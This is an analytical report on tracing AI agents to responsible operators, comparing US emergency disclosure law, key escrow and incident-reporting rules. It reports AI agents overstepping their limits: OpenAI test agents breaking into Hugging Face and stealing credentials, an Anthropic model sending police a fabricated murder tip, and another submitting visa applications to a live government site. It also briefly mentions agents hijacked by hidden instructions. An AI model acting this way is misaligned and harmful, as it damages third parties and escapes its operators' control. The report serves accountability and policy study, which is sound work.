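# Emergency disclosure rules and key escrow as models for tracing AI agents quickly and accountably

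## Why tracing an AI agent sets speed against privacy

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Attribution means linking an agent's action to the session, the account and finally the person or organisation responsible. It is needed when an agent does harm, for example by overloading a website or breaking into a network. The victim usually sees the action but not the person behind it. The company that hosts the model has logs that lead to that person, but cannot tell which of its many sessions did the damage.

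Joining these two halves would be quick if every agent carried its owner's name, or if the company gave customer details to anyone who reported an emergency. Either would considerably reduce privacy. The same conflict has arisen in communications law over telephone records, online accounts and encrypted calls. Governments have let companies disclose data without a court order when someone is in danger, let officials act first and answer to a judge later, and proposed depositing keys or identities with third parties.

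Different parties hold the evidence about an agent because of how agents are built. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A language model does the planning. Software around it, called the "harness", turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the account it runs on, usually runs the harness on its own or rented computers. The model usually runs elsewhere, at a provider. Here, "provider" means any company that holds records needed for attribution, including phone companies and online platforms, but the most important one for agents is the company that hosts the model.

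### The chain from action to person

Suppose a small web shop sells bicycle parts from a single server. A retailer in another country uses an agent to check competitors' prices every night. Somebody at the retailer has told the agent to repeat failed requests immediately, without limit. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the shop's server slows down and some requests fail. The agent repeats them, which slows the server further, and by 3 a.m. no customer can reach the shop. Nobody meant any harm, and the retailer's staff are asleep.

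| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The shop (victim) | Times, pages requested, source addresses, the browser name the agent gives | Which model is involved, and whose account |
| The company that rents the retailer its computer | Which customer uses the address, and how much traffic leaves it | Which model session directs the traffic |
| The model's provider | What went into and came out of the model, when, and under which account | The requests that reached the shop |
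| The retailer (operator) | The agent's settings, tools and task | That the shop is down, until somebody tells it |

Tracing an action in the shop's records to the retailer means identifying the provider, then the session, the account and the legal person.

The shop starts with an internet address. Clark and Landau, in *Untangling Attribution*, a 2010 paper on tracing internet attacks, compare such an address to a street address, which gives a location but not the resident's name. A sender can forge the address, but a price-checking agent needs replies, and those would go to the wrong place, so the address is probably genuine. However, it leads only to a rented computer and doesn't identify the company whose model is directing the traffic. An agent identifier, a label or credential that lets others recognise the agent, would help, but few agents carry a reliable one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*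 (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found seven that publish stable names and address ranges for checking. Six present themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. The shop may therefore have to ask every large provider in turn.

If the shop asks the right provider, the provider can search its session log, which records what went into and came out of the model, when, and under which account. The log does not record what the agent then did on the internet, so a complaint that "an agent is flooding our website" gives the provider's staff very little to search for. A stretch of text from the shop's product pages is more useful, since the agent may have passed that text to the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) builds a search method on this overlap. Even so, the session responsible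 could look unremarkable. If the harness repeats failed requests without calling the model, thousands of hits on the shop may correspond to a handful of model calls.

Linking a session to an account is normally the easiest step, because the provider records the two together. But one task can involve many sessions and models from several companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) stress in *How to Count AIs* that agents can copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish. In their invented case, some of the agents involved in a network intrusion no longer exist by the time the FBI knocks on the user's door. The account may also belong to a company that runs agents for its own customers, and that company then has to continue the search.

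The account must then lead to a legal person. Arbel and colleagues compare this task to the know-your-customer rules that tie bank transactions to identifiable people. The name on an account can be false or belong to a front. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that a definite legal person is not necessarily the responsible one. An outsider can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, in which case the account belongs to the operator but the wrongdoer is someone else.

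Some chains include no model provider. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can then be used without its developer's oversight. If the retailer ran such a model on its own machines, no outside company would hold a session log.

Police can trace an agent as they have long traced people, by following an internet address to the company that rents out the computer and knows its customer. Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods are sufficient for individual incidents and that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. But they argue that each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can work through them. They cite software vulnerabilities as an analogy, where reports rose by 263% between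 2020 and 2025 and the US agency that processes them fell behind. This supports their concern but does not show how large the problem is, because it does not count harmful agents.

### Stopping the action, stopping the source, naming the person

The shop's owner wants the server back online, and the source addresses are enough for that because the owner, or the shop's internet company, can block them within minutes. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, suggests authorising internet and cloud companies in advance to contain large floods automatically. The block doesn't have to be precise. Clark and Landau observe that a defender need only find enough of the attacking machines to make the flood manageable, and that an innocent machine blocked by mistake loses access to one site for a few minutes.

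Blocking an agent leaves it running, so it may be doing the same to a dozen other shops or may return from a new address. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, faced this problem in July 2026, when it contained an intruding agent before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. To stop the agent at its source, someone has to find and suspend its session or account, or reach the operator and have the setting changed. A reasonable deadline is hours, because the damage elsewhere continues in the meantime.

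The provider can suspend the account or warn its holder without telling the shop or the police whose account it is. Suspension won't stop a loop that runs entirely in the harness, because the loop can continue without the model. The company renting out the computer then has to switch it off. A false match, in which a search wrongly identifies an innocent session or account as the source, also does more damage than a wrongly blocked address, because it could shut down the agents of a business that had nothing to do with the incident.

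Naming the person responsible serves compensation, prosecution or a regulator's inquiry. It requires a legal identity and evidence that will hold up in court, but it can usually wait for days or weeks. Clark and Landau write that stopping a network flood requires identifying machines immediately, while bringing the attacker to justice requires identifying a person, though not in real time. Such investigations end with search warrants and money trails more often than with network data. They also require more certainty than stopping an attack does, because a mistake may send the police to the wrong home.

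Even when identifying the operator can wait, a provider needs to set the relevant records aside early, because logs expire. It can do this without disclosing them to anyone. Sometimes, though, the operator's name is needed urgently. If an agent is sending threats for someone who intends to carry them out, suspending the account does not protect the people being threatened. Emergency disclosure, in which a provider hands over user data without a court order because someone may be in danger, is meant for situations of this kind. Suspension is also inadequate, though less seriously so, when an operator opens a new account each time.

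A demand for "attribution within hours" can mean several things. The bicycle shop needs the provider to find and suspend an account, which requires a fast internal search but no disclosure of identity. A rule that makes every incident grounds for disclosing a name reveals more than most victims need.

### Looking up one identity, or watching everyone

An on-demand lookup uses existing records to identify the one party involved after an incident. Standing surveillance continuously collects or inspects everyone's activity or identity, whether or not an incident has occurred. Clark and Landau use the analogy of a shop's security camera, whose recording stays private to the shop unless the shop chooses to release it, say after a robbery, or a court orders it to. They contrast this with a proposal to put "license plates" on internet traffic, compulsory personal identifiers that observers in the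 network could read and record.

Their paper responds to Mike McConnell, a former director of the US National Security Agency, who called in 2010 for re-engineering the internet so that attribution would take milliseconds. They argue that the plates would not stop sophisticated attackers, who work through other people's machines, and would damage privacy and free expression. Much of this also applies to AI agents. If agents had to display a name, the retailer would be exposed to every competitor whose prices it checks, while a criminal using a stolen account would display the victim's name. Constant visibility also doesn't settle who is responsible, because, as He and colleagues remark, watching an anonymous actor in perfect detail can still leave no identifiable defendant.

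But a lookup only works if somebody kept the right records before the incident. Clark and Landau note that internet companies can trace an address to a customer only if they chose to record which customer had it. The same holds for AI providers. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved business customers can have their content excluded from these logs under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. If the retailer has that arrangement, the logs contain no product text from the bicycle shop to search for, even with a court order. Account details and usage statistics may remain, but many accounts are active at two in the morning, so these records may not identify the retailer's.

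Providers have been moving towards keeping less data. Anthropic set a minimum retention period of 30 days for its most capable models and ruled out zero retention. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with OpenAI's approach. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported two weeks later that Anthropic was retreating after complaints from business customers and had promised a system that would "eventually" provide the protections of zero retention. Whether the records needed for a lookup exist therefore depends partly on commercial terms, and customers with sensitive data have good reasons not to want them kept.

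OpenAI's alternative shows that the line between lookup and surveillance can be hard to draw. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for misuse across a customer's related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a problem. Staff see far less than they would in an ordinary log, but the checks run continuously, before any incident, which is half of what standing surveillance means. The checks also offer the bicycle shop limited help, because matching its complaint to a session would require content that the operator can decline to share. A plain 30-day log, by contrast, collects everyone's prompts, but nobody needs to read them until a complaint arrives.

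So the difference is partly one of degree, and depends on how much a provider stores, for how long, and who may look at it on what grounds. The level of detail is also a choice. He and colleagues, some of whom work for the state bodies behind the Chinese identity system they describe, distinguish records that tie an agent's identity to each session, each call or each message. Finer records make attribution stronger but also let a service link an agent's calls over time and build a picture of its operator. The same paper separates association from disclosure, since a system can tie an agent to a verified person without telling the websites it visits who that person is. Whether this protection holds depends on who can link the agent to the person, and under what rules.

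### Seven questions for comparing the cases

Emergency powers over phone records, escrow schemes and searches of AI logs differ in their technology, but the same seven questions apply to each.

1. What triggers the power? It might take a threat to someone's life, a serious crime, or only a web shop that has stopped working.
2. Who decides that the trigger applies: the person asking, the provider, or a judge?
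3. How fast must the answer come, and when does the clock start?
4. Who checks afterwards? After-the-fact review means a check by a judge or other independent body within a fixed time after the use of an emergency power.
5. What must somebody store in advance, about whom, and for how long?
6. How does the provider authenticate the requester? An employee on the night shift may have only an email that appears to come from the police.
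7. What follows if the use was wrong? The consequences may fall on the official who asked or the provider that answered, and the person whose identity came out may or may not ever hear of it.

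## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: a week between containment and attribution

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The agents were taking an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws, and they were looking for the answers. OpenAI did not know that they were attacking another company. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. The two companies worked out on 20 July, partly by chance, that the agents were OpenAI's.

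### Who knew what, and when

Published accounts give different start dates, mainly because they count from different events. OpenAI's technical report starts on 8 July, when the agents began to reach the public internet, and puts the compromise of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, including roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. The first of those times was still the evening of 8 July in California, so the two starting points may be only hours apart. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) treated the four days of activity and the two and a half days inside as time before the attack, but they are how long the attack itself lasted.

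| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Comes under attack; shuts the agents out on the 13th | Runs the test, unaware of the attack |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | Has not connected it with the test |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI, a customer | Asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | Still does not know the source | Gets an internal alert; sees no link to Hugging Face |
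| 20 | Recognises the stolen credentials OpenAI has found | Stops the test; realises its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | Is working with OpenAI on the investigation | Names its models publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that autonomous AI agents ran from start to finish. The company had reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know which model had directed the agents, or whether a provider hosted that model or the attacker was running an open-weight one. If the model was open-weight and run by the attacker, there would have been no provider to ask.

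OpenAI read the disclosure as a worried customer and made an inquiry, which its report dates to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the inquiry under 16 July, in a chronology drawn from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. Two days after the inquiry, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which its security staff traced to the test. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account at a third company.

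On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. According to Willison, OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was the source of the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

### What each delay cost

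The first and last recovered actions were about four and a half days apart. The main damage to Hugging Face occurred during this time, when the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Faster detection would have reduced the damage, but Hugging Face did not need to know the source of the intrusion to end it. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

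Attribution took another seven days, and OpenAI's test kept running for most of them. The agents continued attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July, so OpenAI itself suffered much of the harm from the delay. Files the agents had left in the storage account remained publicly accessible until OpenAI began to preserve and remove them on 20 July. Meanwhile, Hugging Face could not rule out that the same attacker would return by another route.

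Other victims had to wait too. By 28 July, OpenAI had identified four accounts on four outside services that its agents had used during the incident, and a few more that agents had entered in other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners. Nobody outside OpenAI could have compiled the full list before the source was known. Fortunately, the delay probably did little harm, since OpenAI found no other intrusion of comparable severity.

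Four of the seven days came after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. If OpenAI had recognised its agents in that disclosure, it could have stopped the test four days sooner. Only about a day passed between OpenAI's first relevant alert and the match, which suggests that searching its own systems was not the slow part. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response.

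The last step, from the match to the public announcement, took one day and few resources. Shutting down the models involved took longer. OpenAI halted the test on 20 July, but it did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

### The missing channel

The delay arose because Hugging Face did not know which company to ask and had no established way of asking. Privacy was not the cause. The account, the models and the logs all belonged to OpenAI, which could search them without a court order and had no customer to protect, so the US emergency disclosure provision had no bearing on the case.

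Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims will have. Its investigators reconstructed the attack largely from the agents' own logs, which they recovered from a code sandbox, an isolated environment the agents had used. With AI, they analysed the logs in hours instead of days. But the thousands of actions recorded in detail did not reveal whose agents had taken them. The name of an OpenAI server was a much better clue, though a server name may mean little to anyone except the company that runs it.

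OpenAI's staff could have recognised that name, and on 17 July the two companies were already in contact about the intrusion. If Hugging Face had answered OpenAI's inquiry with a list of the server names and accounts in its evidence, OpenAI might have found the match three days earlier. Hugging Face had little reason to do so, because a customer asking about its data does not look like a suspect, and a victim has good reasons to keep the details of an open investigation private.

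Hugging Face did send parts of the attack record to AI companies, but only so that their models could help analyse the logs. Safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Anthropic was not the source of the agents, so a person there who read the requests would not have found the agents in Anthropic's logs. Still, the episode illustrates a problem with reporting an attack through a model's ordinary customer interface. The provider's filters are likely to reject the material it would need for a search.

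The police do not appear to have made the connection either. Forlini wrote on 29 July that it was unclear whether and when the FBI had heard from Hugging Face, and the FBI declined to comment. Emergency tracing orders for computer attacks are another possible tool, but they help most while traffic is still flowing, and this traffic had stopped on 13 July.

The stolen credentials finally connected the two investigations because each side held a copy. They worked much like a marker that a victim plants for a provider to find in its logs, except that nobody had planned it. OpenAI found them while cleaning up its own systems and contacted Hugging Face for a different reason. A victim whose attacker left no such trace, or whose attacker's provider had not happened to look, could have waited much longer for attribution.

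This case was easy in some respects, because OpenAI cooperated once it understood what had happened and the account it had to investigate was its own. With a customer's account, it would have had to search private sessions and decide whether to reveal a name. But the case was also harder than usual, because OpenAI had turned off its customer safeguards to measure what the models could do. A customer's agents might have set off an alarm sooner. A week is therefore a poor estimate of how long attribution normally takes, but it shows that attribution can be slow even when privacy is not an obstacle.

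### A false tip that nobody traced

A second case from the same month took far longer. During a test that involved interacting with randomly selected websites, an Anthropic model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It submitted a fabricated tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip's opening: "I may have information regarding this case."

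*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing a local television station, dates the tip to 18 July. Anthropic detected it in late September (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*) and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). If the July date is right, the police learned where the tip had come from 81 days after it was sent. Detection took roughly ten weeks of that time, and notification took the remaining week or two.

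The police criticised the delay. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that the tip apparently did not divert police resources, so the practical damage seems to have been slight. A false tip that named a suspect could have done much harm in eleven weeks.

Hugging Face knew it had an intruder and wanted to find the source. The Philadelphia police had a message that could have come from any member of the public, so they had no reason to ask an AI company about it. A faster lookup procedure would not have helped them, because a lookup starts with a complaint. Only Anthropic could find out where the message came from, by checking what its own test had done, and the police depended on it to tell them.

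### What companies have to report, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed these incidents, though US law imposes no general duty to do so. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement to reveal dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Congress was considering a bill that would create one. Existing rules apply only to particular kinds of incident. A publicly traded company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident that is material to them, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The state duty can fall on the breached company, so in a case like this one the victim may have to report the breach even if its source does not.

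California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, goes further. Besides publishing how they assess catastrophic risks, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The term mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so the duty probably would not have applied. New York has passed a similar law with a shorter deadline. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports.

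| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | The company decides the incident is material | Four business days | Investors |
| California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's emergency office, or for the 24-hour report an authority such as the police |
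| New York, from January 2027 | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state |
| EU code of practice | The provider learns that its model was involved | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm; five for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office |

All of these deadlines run from when the responsible company discovers the problem. Under the European code, OpenAI's would have started around 20 July, when it learned that its models were probably involved. By then the search for the source was over. The reports also go to regulators or investors, who may tell a victim, but these deadlines do not require them to.

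Anthropic disclosed another set of mistakes. One of its models, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website in May and August. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the disclosure prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI. The task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

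"Immediately" is faster than any deadline in the table, but a company can only disclose what it has noticed. Immediate disclosure would have saved the Philadelphia police a week or two of their 81 days. Hoefer reports that the task force, at its first formal meeting, put a defence official in charge of designing a process for companies to alert the federal government. Such a process could help victims if the government compared both sides' reports, for example by checking Hugging Face's report to law enforcement against anything OpenAI had filed about earlier trouble in its test environment. Companies would have to report near-misses candidly, but Hoefer points out that a candid report could also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. The task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI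 Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

### The October 2026 federal guidance

The day after that meeting, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and may also apply to those that deploy them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI models. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

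One item deals directly with Hugging Face's problem. Under it, organisations would set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents and send information. With such a channel at each large AI company, Hugging Face could have sent its list of server names and storage accounts to all of them on 13 July, and OpenAI would have had a good chance of recognising its own server. But Hugging Face would still have had to contact every company, and each would have had to search its systems promptly on an outsider's word, which a voluntary practice cannot compel.

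The guidance is also too narrow for victims' needs because it covers only "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that its operator did not instruct and that break the operator's limits. The definition excludes attacks that a person ordered and attacks caused by malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads. A victim usually cannot tell which kind of incident it faces. Hugging Face thought it was dealing with a deliberate attacker, and only OpenAI's investigation showed otherwise. A reporting channel would therefore have to accept complaints before anyone knows which kind of incident has occurred.

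Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The inbound channel partly answers that criticism by giving victims somewhere to write, but it doesn't tell them which company to write to. It is also unsettled who should do what behind that channel. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists information sharing and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need work.

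## Emergency disclosure under US law, and how AI companies use it

OpenAI could search the account behind the Hugging Face intrusion and publish what it found because it owned the account. If the agents had belonged to a customer, US law would have limited what OpenAI could tell the police. The main limit is the Stored Communications Act, part of a wider 1986 law on electronic privacy. The Act bans providers from disclosing their users' data except in certain cases, including emergencies.

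### The ban and the emergency exception

Section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code bars providers from giving anyone the contents of communications, such as the text of an email. It also bars them from giving a "governmental entity" records about a customer, such as a name, an address or payment details. Both bans have exceptions, and both apply only to services open to the public, so they don't cover a company that runs an AI model solely for its own staff.

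Subsection (b)(8) contains the emergency exception for contents, and subsection (c)(4) contains a nearly identical one for records. To disclose to a governmental entity under either, a provider must believe "in good faith" that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" to someone requires disclosure "without delay".

"Good faith" refers to the provider's honesty, so a provider that believes a false story has not broken the law. This helps explain why forged requests can succeed. A provider that finds a threat in its own logs can also report it without waiting for the police to ask.

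The danger must be to someone's life or body. That person can be anyone, including the user, and no crime has to be involved. Apple's transparency report for the second half of 2025 gives the example of a missing person whom the police believe to be in danger. A wiped database or a ruined business does not qualify, however large the loss.

The words "without delay" imply that there is no time to get the usual subpoena or warrant. The exception also covers only communications or information "relating to the emergency". If a user threatens a school, the provider can hand over the threat and whatever helps the police find the user, but not unrelated chats.

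Finally, the provider "may" disclose, so it can also refuse, ask for more details or leave the request unanswered. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes that Congress state more clearly that key exceptions of this kind are optional.

The distinction between contents and records is useful for attribution. The text an agent's operator typed is probably content, but the operator's name is a record. Section 2702 restricts what a provider discloses but does not stop it from searching its own logs. A provider could therefore match a victim's evidence against its session logs and, in an emergency, give the police only a name.

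### How Congress loosened the test

Congress created the emergency exceptions in the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001. The original test was stricter in most respects, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*.

| Year | Test for contents | Test for records |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Provider "reasonably believes" that "immediate danger" requires disclosure without delay | Provider "reasonably believes" that "immediate danger" justifies disclosure |
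| 2002 | Provider "in good faith, believes" that "danger" requires disclosure without delay | No change |
| 2006 | No change | Same as for contents |

Under the 2001 wording, a court could have asked whether a sensible company would have believed the police. Since 2002, a company has been allowed to disclose contents on an honest but mistaken belief, even if a more careful company would have avoided the mistake. The 2002 amendment also removed the word "immediate", so the harm can be some way off as long as the disclosure is urgent. It also let companies disclose contents to government bodies in general, where the 2001 exception had covered only law enforcement agencies.

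Congress did not change the test for records until 2006, when it loosened the test in some ways and tightened it in others. An emergency previously had only to "justify" disclosing records, but now it must "require" disclosure without delay, and the records must relate to the emergency.

In the same year, Congress added subsection (d), which requires the Attorney General to report annually to the House and Senate judiciary committees the number of accounts whose contents the Justice Department received through emergency disclosures. Where the department closed an investigation without charges, the report must also summarise why the provider made the disclosure. In 2015, Congress extended the count, but not the summaries, to records. The duty applies only to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, so the report would not cover a chat log that a county sheriff obtained by inventing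 an emergency.

### What the Act leaves out

US law does not require a judge to review an emergency disclosure, before or after it happens. A court is likely to examine the disclosure only if the user sues or faces a prosecution that relies on the data. Some other legal systems let officials act first but require a court to review the action within days.

Section 2702 does not require anyone to tell users that their data was disclosed, so they may never find out. Although emergency disclosure is meant to be fast, the section also sets no deadline, so a provider can take days to respond.

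Evidence from an improper disclosure can also be hard to keep out of a trial, because the Act has no rule excluding it. Pell and Salgado propose one for specified violations, along with notice to users. Their Brookings article, *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), describes a separate proposal to exclude contents that a provider discloses unlawfully. A defendant can still invoke the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, but it may not cover data that a company volunteers. One expert cited in the article makes this argument about phone location data.

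A user can sue over a knowing violation, but sections 2703(e) and 2707(e) protect providers that rely in good faith on what the Act permits. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim by a customer whose phone records Verizon had given to a detective who filled in its emergency form. A provider therefore runs little legal risk if it checks the form and believes it, and the Act does not penalise a provider that refuses a request. How carefully providers examine requests depends mostly on their own policies.

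### What counts as an emergency when an agent does the harm

The emergency exception covers damage to computers only if it endangers people. The agent that took the bicycle shop offline put nobody in physical danger, so its provider could not use the exception to give the police the retailer's name. The Hugging Face intrusion was far more serious, but it would not have qualified either. If an agent disabled the system that a hospital uses to check drug doses, a provider could honestly believe that patients were at risk. The flood of traffic that hit the shop might also qualify as an emergency if it hit an ambulance dispatch centre.

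In the first hour of an attack, a hospital may not know whether the intruder has reached anything that patients depend on. The law's current wording helps because the provider needs only an honest belief that there is danger, not proof. But the provider still has to know what kind of organization is under attack, and it may not be able to tell from its own logs. An agent probing a server can look much the same whether the server runs an online shop or schedules surgery.

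Without an emergency, the police need a subpoena or another form of legal process to get the retailer's name. The shop doesn't, at least under this Act, because Congress banned the disclosure of records only to governments. Subsection (c)(6) lets a provider give records, though not contents, to "any person other than a governmental entity". If the shop persuaded the retailer's AI provider that one of the provider's customers was responsible, the provider could name that customer to the shop, but not to a police officer who asked informally.

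(c)(6) is potentially the fastest route in the Act for a victim, but it is worryingly loose. It requires neither an emergency nor proof of harm, and it would allow disclosure to one of the retailer's competitors who was posing as a victim. Protection against this has to come from other privacy laws, contracts and company policies. In April, OpenAI (2026) published rules for people seeking user data in civil cases. It responds to validly served requests, and notifies the user first where legal and appropriate. The retailer might therefore need to file a lawsuit to get a name that the Act would let OpenAI disclose the same morning.

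A lawsuit might not produce the retailer's prompts. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas and probably bars AI providers from handing over the contents of chats in response to one. The shop's lawyers would first have to identify the retailer and then demand the chats from it, since it can retrieve them from its own account.

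Some of the other exceptions could help:

- A provider can disclose with the customer's consent. If it passed on the shop's complaint, an embarrassed retailer might well agree.
- It can disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. That might apply if an agent had attacked the provider too, but it does not extend to the property of a shop.
- It can give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A match from a deliberate search of the logs would be hard to call inadvertent.

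### Whether the Act covers AI services at all

All of this assumes that AI companies count as providers under the 1986 Act. The Act covers an "electronic communication service", which lets users send or receive communications, and a "remote computing service", which offers the public computer storage or processing. Colorado Lawyer found no reported decision that squarely settles whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication, though it expects courts to hold that it is.

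In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act covers exchanges with AI models. US courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though a computer is on the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents. Prompts resemble search queries, and she argues that the model's responses are contents too. She also cites Salgado and Pell's argument, based on the Act's legislative history, that a prompt to an AI service qualifies even if no second person ever receives it.

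The US government seems to agree that the Act applies, or at least to act as if it does. In September 2025, investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from the wording of his prompts, and their application cited the Act. Pfefferkorn reads the citation as a concession that the Act applies, but admits that the agent may have just reused a template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

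The best argument against coverage rests on a condition in the Act. A remote computing service must keep contents confidential only if it holds them solely to provide storage or processing, and has no authority to access them for other services. An AI company that trains its models on chats arguably does more than that. In 2024, a California appeals court reasoned similarly about Snapchat and Facebook messages, and the state's supreme court then agreed to review the ruling. If the argument succeeded, protection could depend on the contract. A business customer whose terms rule out training might be protected while a user of the free version was not.

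The condition applies only to contents held by remote computing services. The ban on giving records to the government has no such condition, so the police still need an emergency or legal process to get a name from an AI company, as long as the company is a covered provider of either kind. If AI users lost on this point, what they typed would be more exposed than their identities.

Agents make it even harder to tell how the Act applies. Software writes most of the messages between a harness and a model. Pfefferkorn's comparison with websites should still hold, since browsers also exchange many messages that nobody types. But it is less clear who the customer is when a start-up sells agents that run on another company's model. The model's provider may know only the start-up, which may itself be a provider with customers to protect. Lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie, a US law firm,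 thought that many chatbots probably fall under the Act. But they warned that a court might see a weaker claim to privacy where several layers of agents and plug-ins give many companies access to the data.

The Fourth Amendment would matter much more if the Act did not apply. Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in 2018 for phone location records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether the doctrine covers chatbot histories. Without the Act, an AI company could therefore volunteer a user's chats to the police even when nobody was in danger, and the user might have no constitutional objection. Attribution would be quicker, but users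 would have to rely on the company's own rules to protect their privacy.

### How AI companies answer emergency requests

So far, the large AI companies have written those rules as though the Act applies. OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January, requires a warrant or its equivalent for contents and at least a subpoena for records (OpenAI, 2026). Where there is danger of death or serious physical injury, OpenAI may disclose data without them if it believes the data is necessary to prevent the harm. Anthropic uses almost the same words. Both tests are narrower than the Act's, which requires only that the data relate to the emergency. Apple and Meta are also stricter than the Act requires. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* refers to "imminent risk", and Apple to "imminent danger", although Congress removed the word "immediate" from the Act long ago.

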